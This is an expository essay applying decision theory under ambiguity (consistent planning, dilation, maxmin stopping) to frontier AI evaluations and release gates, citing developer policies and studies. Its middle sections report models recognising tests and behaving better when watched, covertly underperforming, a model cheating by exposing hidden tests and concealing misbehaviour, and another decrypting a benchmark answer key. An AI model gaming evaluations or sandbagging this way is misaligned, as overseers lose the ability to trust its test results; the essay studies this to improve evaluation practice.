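The economist Robert Strotz proposed consistent planning in the 1950s for people whose preferences change over time. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (Huang and Yu, 2021) describes a planner who knows that their future selves may overturn a plan and treats this as a constraint. The planner chooses the best present action within that constraint, assuming that each future self will reason the same way.

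The developer in the repeated-rounds example can reason backwards from the last round. It would release the model after four clean rounds and keep testing after one, two or three. After the first clean round, it would change its mind about how many rounds to run, because the worst-case expected cost is then 3.00 for three more and 3.08 for two more. Starting to test therefore means planning for four rounds, with a worst-case expected cost of 3.55. The worst-case expected cost of shelving the model at once is 3.50, so the developer shelves it without testing.

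A developer that doesn't look ahead does worse than one that does, because it starts testing with the intention of stopping after three clean rounds and then runs a fourth. This has a higher expected loss than shelving the model at once, at every probability of danger in the developer's set, from 30 to 70 percent.

Economists often describe consistent planning as a game among a person's successive selves. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) instead derives it from one person's preferences over decision trees, which set out later choices and information. That person can prefer a tree with fewer options. In the example, the developer would pay up to 0.50 to remove the option of a fourth round, because without that option it would carry out the three-round plan.

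### Testing in continuous time

Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2024), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, analyse a consistent planner who can stop testing at any moment. The world is in one of two states, and each of two irreversible actions suits a different one. Waiting costs the planner c per unit of time. Conclusive evidence for one of the states arrives at rate λ if that state is true and never arrives otherwise. The paper's examples are a biotech executive looking for proof that a drug works and a theorist trying to prove a theorem.

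For a release decision, the conclusive evidence is a flag that proves the model is dangerous, and the two actions are shelving the model and releasing it. As long as no flag appears, the probability of danger p under each prior falls at the rate λp(1 − p). Each month without a flag therefore lowers the probability of danger under every prior, so there is no dilation.

In the formal model, which state is better must depend on the action taken. A developer that releases an AI model must be better off if the AI model is safe, and one that shelves it must be better off if it is dangerous. Otherwise, the same end of the range would always be the worst case, and the decision maker would act like someone with a single prior at that end.

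Suppose, again as an illustration, that either mistake costs 10, testing costs 0.9 per month, and it takes a month on average to catch a dangerous model. A developer with a single prior would release the model once the probability of danger fell to

c / (λ × loss from releasing a dangerous model) = 0.9 / (1 × 10) = 9 percent.

Without a flag, the probability would reach this point after about 1.5 months if it started at 30 percent, or about 3.2 months if it started at 70 percent.

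Auster and colleagues show that the best advance plan is usually the one a single-prior developer would choose at the probability where its best plan has the highest expected cost. For a starting range of 30 to 70 percent, that probability is about 46 percent, and the plan is to release the model after 2.2 months without a flag. The plan's expected cost is 1.95 whether the model is safe or dangerous.

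The best plan can also require drawing lots if the hardest probability is one at which a single-prior developer would be indifferent between shelving and testing. Similarly, if lots were allowed in the repeated-rounds example, the developer would shelve the model at once with probability 2/7 and otherwise release it after two clean rounds. The expected cost would be 2.86 at every probability of danger.

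### Why testing runs long and sometimes stops early

After 2.2 months without a flag, the developer that planned to release the model hesitates, because its upper probability of danger is still about 21 percent and its main worry is now releasing a dangerous model. If it follows the maxmin rule, it keeps testing until the upper probability falls to 9 percent, which takes 3.2 months. Auster and colleagues compare this to the sunk cost fallacy, because from the outside the decision maker seems unable to give up on a search that has found nothing.

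A developer that foresees this would like to avoid it. Early on, the developer worries that the model is probably safe and that it will later test the model for too long. Releasing the model immediately would prevent the excessive testing, but would be very harmful if the model is dangerous.

When the range is wide enough, the solution is to randomize. In the example, the developer tests for about 0.4 months. From then until about 1.0 months, it keeps testing but releases the model at random at a rate of about 0.2 per month. If no flag appears, it has a 12 percent chance of releasing the model during this period, and if it doesn't, it tests until 3.2 months have passed.

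| Developer | When it releases a model without a flag | Worst-case expected cost at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to its best plan | After 2.2 months | 1.95 |
| Does not foresee its later choices | After 3.2 months | 2.38 |
| Foresees its later choices | With a 12% chance between 0.4 and 1.0 months, otherwise after 3.2 months | 2.34 |

The random releases balance the loss from more testing, which arises mainly if the model is safe, against the loss from immediate release, which arises only if it is dangerous. At the right rate of release, the expected loss from that moment on is the same whether the model is safe or dangerous, so neither end of the range is worse. In the example, the monthly rate is this expected loss divided by 10.

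"Stopping early" here means releasing the model while its upper probability of danger is still between 46 and 61 percent. In the theorist's case, it means giving up on a theorem after a few failed attempts, which is much less serious.

Stopping early can also mean shelving the model without testing it. This option becomes more attractive as the range rises, and the prospect of excessive testing later makes a planner choose it sooner than someone with a single prior at the bottom of the range would. In the repeated-rounds example, a developer with a single prior of 30 percent would have run one round, but the planner, whose worst case was also at 30 percent, shelved the model.

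Randomizing helps only if the imagined opponent must choose the worst prior before the random draw. If the opponent can choose afterwards, each outcome of the draw has its own worst case, so randomizing offers no protection. Auster and colleagues show that early stopping still occurs in this second case. With equal losses and enough ambiguity, a planner who can't randomize stops for certain at an isolated point, although she would continue testing if her range were slightly higher or slightly lower.

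Consistent planning doesn't always determine what to do. When testing costs are in an intermediate range, several patterns of behaviour are stable, because the self at any one moment can't gain by deviating alone. Auster and colleagues exclude the patterns that are worse for every self. They note that Siniscalchi's version breaks ties in favour of the earlier self.

### More ambiguity

Ambiguity in this model is the gap in log-odds between the two ends of the range, and it stays constant as long as no flag appears. With the costs above, random release becomes worthwhile when the upper odds are more than about 3.6 times the lower odds. A range of 35 to 65 percent is slightly too narrow for this, so the developer would test continuously until the upper probability fell to 9 percent.

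A wider range makes the earliest time at which the decision maker might stop earlier and the latest time later, at least when testing is cheap enough. Auster and colleagues also calculate the average length of testing when the range is centred on the true probability. If the state the decision maker is looking for is unlikely enough, a wider range makes testing last longer on average.

In the extreme case, the range runs from 0 to 100 percent and does not narrow however long testing continues without a flag. In the example, the developer then releases the model at a constant rate of 0.3 per month until a flag appears. It tests a safe model for 3.3 months on average and a dangerous one for about 0.8 months, and it releases 23 percent of dangerous models. The expected cost is 3.0 whether the model is safe or dangerous. Average testing time therefore increases as dangerous models become rarer,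 whereas a developer with an accurate single prior would stop testing once they were rare enough.

The main results also hold when evidence arrives gradually and can point either way. In another extension, the decision maker can look for proof of either state. She may then split her effort between the two searches as a hedge, in which case she continues until she knows which state is true.

But more caution can also shorten a search. Huang and Yu study an investor whose option pays a known amount when exercised but has an ambiguous future value. The investor weighs the worst case against the best case, and the more weight the worst case gets, the sooner the investor exercises the option. Exercising it ends the investor's ambiguity, whereas a developer that stops testing still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

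### Releasing a flagged model or avoiding the test

Both approaches can recommend choices that are hard to defend. In the two-result test, a committed developer would release even a flagged model.

The developer could try to prevent this by ruling out, before the test, every plan that releases a flagged model. The best remaining plan would be never to release, which would give up the 0.1 from always releasing. If the developer thinks that loss is worth accepting, it doesn't fully accept the worst-case comparison used to choose the original plan, and has less reason to bind itself to that plan.

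A consistent planner skips that test if it can and releases the model. It earns as much as the committed developer, but nobody learns what the test would have shown. The calculation leaves out the value a flag might have had to people studying how models behave under evaluation, or to another developer with a similar model.

In the repeated-rounds example, the planner gives up testing that would have been useful to it as well. It shelves every safe model, while the three-round plan would release all of them. Shelving at once still has a lower expected loss if the probability of danger is above 40 percent, so the planner's choice is worse only in the lower part of its probability range.

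The case for committing to a plan is stronger in the repeated-rounds example than in the two-result test. Releasing a model after three clean rounds is a sensible plan, and it never requires the developer to release a model that has failed a test. The case would be weaker if the model did something during testing that the plan did not cover.

Consistent planning requires less willpower, but the developer has to predict its own later choices correctly, and a small change in the range can change those choices. If the top of the range were 66 percent instead of 70, three clean rounds would lower the upper probability to 19.5 percent. A fourth round would then no longer be worth running, so the developer could trust itself to stop after three and would test the model instead of shelving it.

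## Whether evaluations of frontier models are evidence that dilates

The two-result test dilates the probability of danger because nobody knows whether a dangerous model passes more or less often than a safe one. The example assumed this doubt, but in a real evaluation it is reasonable only if dangerous models might recognise the test and behave well enough to pass more often than safe ones.

### How much recognition dilation requires

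In that example, safe models test clean 80 percent of the time. Suppose a dangerous model tests clean 40 percent of the time when it mistakes the test for real use, and always tests clean when it recognises it. If it recognises the test with probability a, its overall chance of testing clean is

q = a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.6a.

This exceeds 80 percent once a is above two-thirds. An evaluator who is confident that dangerous models recognise and exploit fewer than two tests in three can treat a clean result as evidence of safety, though weaker evidence than if models never recognised tests. If the evaluator can't rule out a higher rate, a clean result dilates the range of risk.

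The failure rate of safe models also limits how far a clean result can raise the probability of danger. If a test flags a share f of safe models, a clean result can multiply the odds of danger by at most 1/(1 − f), because dangerous models pass at most 100 percent of the time. In the two-result test f is 20 percent, so a clean result can raise the probability of danger from 10 to 12.2 percent. If f were 1 percent, one clean result could raise it only to 10.1 percent and ten in a row to 10.9 percent, compared with 50.9 percent after ten in the original example. The test would still meet the definition of dilation, but the increase would affect few release decisions.

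### Whether models recognise tests

Current models can often tell a test from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation (413 did) or from real use (333 did). For a random pair with one transcript of each kind, the models ranked the evaluation as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

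Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's answer to such a question doesn't show whether it recognised the test while doing the task.

Evaluators can instead count how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it may be in a test. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 10 to 15 percent of the time in behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 percent for earlier models. Anthropic found a significantly higher rate in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its previous models.

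A model may detect that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. In every model, a simple classifier that read this activity distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the classifier's score hardly predicted which answers did. The classifier may respond partly to the format of benchmark questions, so its success doesn't prove that the models were hiding awareness of the test.

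Anthropic has also looked for internal signs of awareness. Claude Mythos Preview showed such signs in about 29 percent of test transcripts, according to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*.

The table uses three of these measurements in the formula for q. The measurements come from models that nobody has shown to be dangerous, and the calculation assumes that a dangerous model passes every test it recognises as a test.

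| Measure of recognition | Share | Chance q that a dangerous model tests clean | Danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted mentions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10–15% | 46–49% | 6.0–6.4% |
| Internal signs, Claude Mythos Preview | about 29% | about 57% | about 7.4% |
| Answers when asked, three frontier models | over 83% | about 90% or more | about 11.1% or more |

A clean result is bad news only in the last row, which uses the measure least suited to the purpose. That measure is the average share of questions that the models answered with "evaluation" on some of the benchmarks in Li and colleagues' study. In a separate comparison, six models also gave that answer about half the time for real use. But the smaller figures may miss cases where a model recognizes an evaluation without showing it. An evaluator can reasonably think a clean result is probably good news and still be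 unable to rule out that it is bad news.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Several experiments suggest that some models behave better when they recognise a test. Heidari and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Apollo Research and OpenAI examined covert actions, where a model hides what it is doing. Reasoning about being evaluated made models act covertly less often, so part of the improvement after training against scheming may have come from models recognising the test. Models also mentioned evaluation much more often after training aimed only at their abilities.

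Anthropic found a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by steering the model, which means altering its internal activity as it runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering against awareness of being tested made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios designed to tempt the model. Marius Hobbhahn explains in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Anthropic weakened internal features associated with fake, suspicious or fictional content. These features may affect more than awareness of tests, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of that awareness.

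Other work points to small effects. Heidari and colleagues cite a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had little effect on benchmark behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1 percent. This gap is the difference in a model's compliance rate depending on whether it has reason to think its outputs are under observation. Anthropic reported concerning hints of awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 but "only modest behavioral effects".

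These findings can all be correct, because the studies used different models and tests. The studies mostly measured awareness that models put into words. Heidari and colleagues describe an experiment in which training models on documents about how evaluations work made them score as safer, even though they did not mention a test. Removing a model's remarks about tests would not reveal such an effect.

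Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, complied with prompts that test safeguards 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of instruction-following than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. The researchers then took reasoning that had not mentioned a test and inserted statements treating the prompt as one kind of test or the other, and 10 of 11 insertions changed compliance in the expected direction. Li and colleagues add that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it recognises that its actions have no consequences. A harmless model could fail a safety test for that reason, which would raise f and make it easier for a dangerous model to outscore it.

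### The missing comparison with safe models

None of these experiments shows that dangerous models pass more often than safe ones. They compare a model that recognises a test with the same model when it doesn't, or with a version trained differently. If recognition improves behaviour, the test makes the model look safer than it will be in use. That is a serious fault in the test, but it isn't enough to produce dilation.

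Suppose that recognising an evaluation raises the pass rate of dangerous models from 40 to 90 percent. If the pass rate of safe models stays at 80 percent, a pass becomes evidence that a model is dangerous. If it rises from 80 to 95 percent, a pass remains slight evidence that a model is safe. Measuring only dangerous models would show the same large effect in both cases.

Researchers can train a model to behave differently during evaluations than in ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one that adds type hints, which are harmless notes in code, only when it is being evaluated. Researchers can use such a model to test detection methods, but not to learn how often a model that became dangerous without anyone intending it would pass a safety test.

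METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, gives the clearest expert statement that a clean record might be bad news. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and saw the model cheat, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured, because OpenAI's ability to catch these incidents suggested that it would catch worse ones. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

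An evaluator might share this worry and also think that a well-behaved model may have been trained better. A clean record would then raise the probability of danger under the first view and lower it under the second, and visible misbehaviour would do the reverse. If the evaluator starts from an exact probability and keeps both views open, either result widens that probability into a range, so the evidence dilates.

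METR did not make this calculation or give any probabilities. Its reassurance was mainly about OpenAI's monitoring rather than whether the model itself is dangerous. An evaluator with a wide starting range also might not meet the definition of dilation. Still, the worry is realistic. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. A reader who shares METR's concern would want to know how easily the model could have hidden such properties before deciding how much this should reassure them.

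Evaluators sometimes set aside a test that the model recognised as a test. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had shown clear awareness of being tested in all three, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent real situations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment for a similar reason. Leaving out a result keeps the earlier range but assumes that the result is uninformative, as does keeping the 10 percent in the two-result test.

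### Why tests of ability mostly point one way

The doubt is much smaller when the question is what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that success at a task establishes a lower bound on a model's abilities, but failure does not establish an upper bound. A model may fail because the evaluator used poor prompts or tools, or because it deliberately underperformed.

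In one test, GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit a common type of software flaw, and it succeeded in 5 percent of cases. With better scaffolding (the software and instructions that surround a model), it succeeded in 71 percent of cases on a single attempt and in all of them with several attempts. The early failures were weak evidence that the model couldn't do the task, but nobody needed to treat them as evidence that it could.

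Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn the asymmetry into a formal model. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each can detect and estimate an AI system's level by the most severe danger it demonstrates. They assume that no test can detect a danger above the system's true level, y_t. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. Its chance of being no higher than x, for x below y_t, is

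F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from x to y_t,

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. Suppose, as an illustration, that a system is one unit above a danger threshold and that r is 2 throughout that interval. The tests then miss the crossing with probability e^(−2), or about 13.5 percent.

If the chance that a system is above the threshold starts at 10 percent, a negative result from these tests lowers it to 1.5 percent. If the evaluator also allows that the tests might miss every such system, the range after a negative result is 1.5 to 10 percent. Deliberate underperformance can make a negative result uninformative, but it can't make that result raise the chance above 10 percent. A positive result proves that the system is above the threshold. Neither result leaves a range that extends on both sides of 10 percent, so the test does not cause dilation.

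The possibility that a model covertly underperformed can keep the upper probability from falling after a negative result. Transformer quotes OpenAI as writing that it would probably be unable to catch GPT-6 Astra if the model did this. An evaluator who accepts this must allow that a negative result may be uninformative, unless other evidence makes underperformance unlikely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. This warning does not go as far as calling the absence of failures evidence of danger.

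A model can occasionally seem to have an ability it lacks. Heidari and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded twice across 1,266 problems and failed in another 16 attempts. A correct answer obtained this way doesn't show that the model could find the information, although it does show other abilities that an evaluator may care about. If 2 in 1,266 incapable models produced such a false success, a negative result could raise the odds that a model has the ability by less than 0.2 percent.

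The asymmetry holds for claims about specific abilities, such as finding a security flaw or manipulating people in a controlled experiment. A success shows conclusively that the model can do the task tested, but Barnett and Thiergart caution that performance may not carry over to different tasks in the real world. The asymmetry is weaker for claims about what a model will choose to do. Barnett and Thiergart consider misbehaviour in a tempting scenario to be evidence of misalignment, but they don't consider good behaviour there to be robust evidence of alignment. Even the misbehaviour is ambiguous if a harmless model may misbehave because it knows the scenario is artificial. Research cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* finds that models are more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations, so a model's recognition that it is being tested is most likely to be a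 problem for claims about its choices, where the asymmetry is weaker.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol look like an extreme case of widening. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. On its task suite, METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of scaffolding. Some of Sol's submissions contained code to expose hidden tests, and in one task Sol extracted source code that revealed the answer.

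| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard method gives the first row, but METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. For comparison, METR had estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper end was about five times the lower end. For Sol, that ratio is eight if METR counts cheating attempts as failures and nearly 900 if it excludes them.

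The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes mostly from disagreement about what to measure. Someone who wants to know how well Sol works within the rules should not credit it for stealing an answer, while someone worried about what Sol could achieve by any means might count at least some of the exploits as successes. Estimates of these two quantities could differ even if everyone had unlimited data and the same prior. The interval in the middle row is huge because leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

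It is also uncertain what cheating reveals, since a model may cheat because it can't solve a task or because cheating is quicker. Suppose, as an illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that a model can reliably do day-long tasks without cheating. Models without this ability cheat on such a task 30 percent of the time, while models with it cheat at an unknown rate between 10 and 50 percent. When they don't cheat, models with the ability succeed 80 percent of the time and models without it succeed 10 percent of the time.

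| Result on one task | Probability of the ability afterwards |
|---|---|
| Honest success | 59–72% |
| Honest failure | 3.8–6.7% |
| Cheating | 7.7–29.4% |

Cheating widens the probability of the ability from exactly 20 percent to a range that extends above and below it. An honest success or failure instead moves the whole range to one side of 20 percent, so the test doesn't dilate that probability. On this account, METR's difficulty with Sol combines widening after one kind of result with disagreement about what to measure.

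METR's published figures can't establish dilation because they are confidence intervals for a length of time, not ranges for the probability of an event, and they cover only one set of results. METR's overall judgment also stayed much narrower than the table might suggest. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

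METR's wide interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reflects a shortage of hard tasks. In May 2026, METR put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there is little data on where it starts to fail. If Mythos Preview had failed more of these tasks, its estimated horizon would have been shorter and its interval probably narrower. The wide interval is not a sign of dilation, because everyone agrees that more successes point to a longer horizon.

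### The data that would show dilation

To observe dilation, researchers would need assessors' ranges from before and after an evaluation, and none of the studies above collected both. The two groups in the first section's example gave estimates twice, but in response to each other's arguments rather than a new test result.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) address the related question of how confident a reader should be in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They use language models as the experts in their version of the Delphi method, in which a panel makes and revises estimates. They find that 95 percent confidence in a small, seven-part fragment of a safety case requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each part. Their calculation doesn't track how a panel's range changes when a new test result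 arrives.

A suitable study would first define the event precisely, for example that a given model takes a seriously harmful action without authorisation in its first six months of use. Before the evaluation, each assessor would give a range for the event's probability and the range they would hold after each possible result. They must give these ranges in advance because dilation depends on every possible result, and only one will occur. Suppose a panel starts at 4 to 12 percent. The evaluation dilates this range if the panel expects to move to 3 to 15 percent after a clean result and 2 to 30 percent after a flag. It does not if the panel expects to move to 1 to 5 percent after a clean result and 10 to 40 percent after a flag.

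Assessors may not adopt the ranges they expect to, so the researchers should ask them again after the result. The researchers could also give randomly chosen assessors realistic reports of a clean or a flagged result for a fictional model, and give a control group no result. The control group would show how much ranges drift when people just reconsider the question. Keeping each person's answers separate would show whether the panel's range widened because its members disagree or because individual members became less certain.

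The most useful extra question would be how often each assessor expects dangerous and safe models to pass the test. If every assessor thinks safe models pass more often, a pass should lower everyone's probability of danger. A reported upward widening of the range would then suggest a mistake in updating or some other change of mind. If some think dangerous models pass more often, the researchers could calculate how far each assessor's range should move and compare the result with the range the assessor gives. The answers would also show whether assessors who distrust a test think it is uninformative or think it favours dangerous models.

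## What the views imply for release gates

The gate in the earlier examples compares an upper probability of danger with a tolerance limit. The frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and set out what the developer will do once a model has them. But a developer often can't tell whether a model has one of these abilities, and it faces the same doubt in the next round.

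### How developers decide on release

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also adds one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

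Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to sabotage high-stakes work, and one concerns systems that automate research or dramatically accelerate it. For each threshold, the policy lists protections that Anthropic plans to adopt and a more demanding standard for the whole industry, under which developers should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. The policy doesn't give a probability, a range or an upper bound for acceptable risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is adequate, and the Risk Report has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

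Earlier versions were closer to a strict gate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic first committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model go ahead with its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it gave no number for this margin. Anthropic had dropped a fixed sixfold buffer in October 2024, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

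The current policy commits Anthropic to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument would be the same whether risk was expressed as a range or a single number.

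Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August states its conclusions in words. It calls severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims that use only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several lines of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. One possible common cause of failure, which the report lists among its limitations, is that evaluation awareness is more prevalent than Anthropic believes.

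OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a few areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open new ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that High capability requires safeguards before deployment and Critical capability requires them during development. An internal group makes recommendations, management decides, and new data can reopen an assessment. OpenAI defines both levels in words, without a probability. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability.

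The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on early-warning tests, each with an alert threshold low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round. Signatories to the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define risk tiers in advance, mainly by capability, and to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must add a safety margin for errors in their own assessments, and must generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can give estimates in numbers or words, and the Code doesn't set an acceptable probability.

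A safety margin partly serves the same purpose as an upper probability, because under either one a best estimate just below the risk threshold isn't enough for release. But a fixed margin doesn't grow when a puzzling result widens the range, so an evaluator who uses one has to decide after each round whether it is still large enough.

### Acting on a danger that nobody can rule out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is at this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter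 security requirements, and monitored the model's actions during training and evaluation. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary.

OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra had the capability, without needing to believe that it probably did. A gate based on an upper probability works the same way. OpenAI gave no numerical limit, but its decision implies one, since a developer can hardly ever reduce the upper probability to zero.

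To see how low the limit might reasonably be, suppose the probability that a model has a dangerous ability is between 5 and 40 percent. The developer can continue as before, continue with strict controls, or stop.

| Option | Value if the model lacks the ability | Value if it has the ability | Worst case over 5–40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 10 | −90 | −30 |
| Continue with controls | 7 | −5 | 2.2 |
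| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maxmin rule recommends controls, which are also the best choice at every probability in the range. They are better than continuing as before when the probability is above 3.4 percent, and better than stopping when it is below 58 percent. A "cannot rule out" decision is not evidence of ambiguity aversion, because a developer with a single probability of 5 percent would make the same choice. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention ambiguity aversion.

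The two approaches differ if the range starts lower, say at 1 percent. A developer whose best estimate is 3 percent would then continue as before, while one that follows the maxmin rule would add controls.

Leaving the stricter tier is harder than entering it. If the model fails every later test of the ability but may be underperforming on purpose, the upper probability stays at 40 percent unless separate evidence shows that the tests work. A developer with this kind of gate should therefore decide in advance what evidence would allow it to lift the controls. Otherwise, a precaution taken on preliminary results could become permanent by default. This recommendation is an inference from the limit on uninformative tests and does not come from any of the frameworks.

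### One threshold and three answers

A release gate's result can depend heavily on which part of a range the gate uses, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One way to cross that threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

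In August, Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it "plausible" that they had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the Risk Report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed. METR and Anthropic could thus largely agree about the evidence and still give different answers, because a crossing is "plausible" if the upper end of the range is past the threshold, even when the middle of the range leads researchers to lean against it.

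METR also measured how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a gate used this measure alone with a limit of 2, the model would be below the limit at the best estimate and above it at the upper end of the interval. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* puts METR's overall judgment at about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3, which also extends to both sides of the limit. These ranges are for a rate of progress, not the probability of an event, and the benchmark interval doesn't show how much of the acceleration AI caused.

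Anthropic then gave a third answer in a filing of 10 November, which Zinner quotes. It determined that it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where research is heading.

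Acting on a forecast has an advantage here, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast, since Anthropic has not published enough of the evidence. A developer could make such decisions easier to judge by stating beforehand whether its gate uses the best estimate or the upper end of the range, and whether it applies to present models or expected ones.

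Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and systematic alignment assessments, but does not by itself stop a release. It also requires outside review of any Risk Report whose public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions.

### What each view advises

The views on dilation and plan reversal lead to different advice about the four choices a developer must make when testing in rounds.

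| View | Whether to run a test | When to fix the decision rule | Range for the next round | When to stop testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the wider range and decide after each result | Avoid it if the later choices would be worse than not testing | No need to fix it beyond the current round | Carry forward every prior | When another round no longer improves the current worst case |
| Use a single probability | Yes, if the test is free | At any time, since the plan and the later choice agree | Carry forward by Bayes' rule | When another round has a higher cost than its expected benefit |
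| Use an updating rule that protects the plan | Yes, if the test is free | Before the first result | Carry forward, dropping some priors or adding offsets | At the point set in the plan |
| Make the set of priors rectangular | Yes, if the test is free and the set is already fixed | Before the first round, together with the order of tests | Carry forward the rectangular set | When stopping has a better worst case than any way of continuing |
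| Commit to the first plan | Yes, if the test is free | Before the first round | Carry forward, without reopening the plan | At the point set in the plan |
| Plan around later reversals | Only if the plan that will really be followed is better than not testing | In each round, after predicting later choices | Carry forward every prior | Often later than in the best first plan, but sometimes before any test |

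The rules in the first column come from the literature, as does the advice, based on Good's theorem, that someone who holds a single probability should run free tests. Much of the rest is an inference from how the rules behave in the examples, since most of the papers are about bets, investments or statistical decisions.

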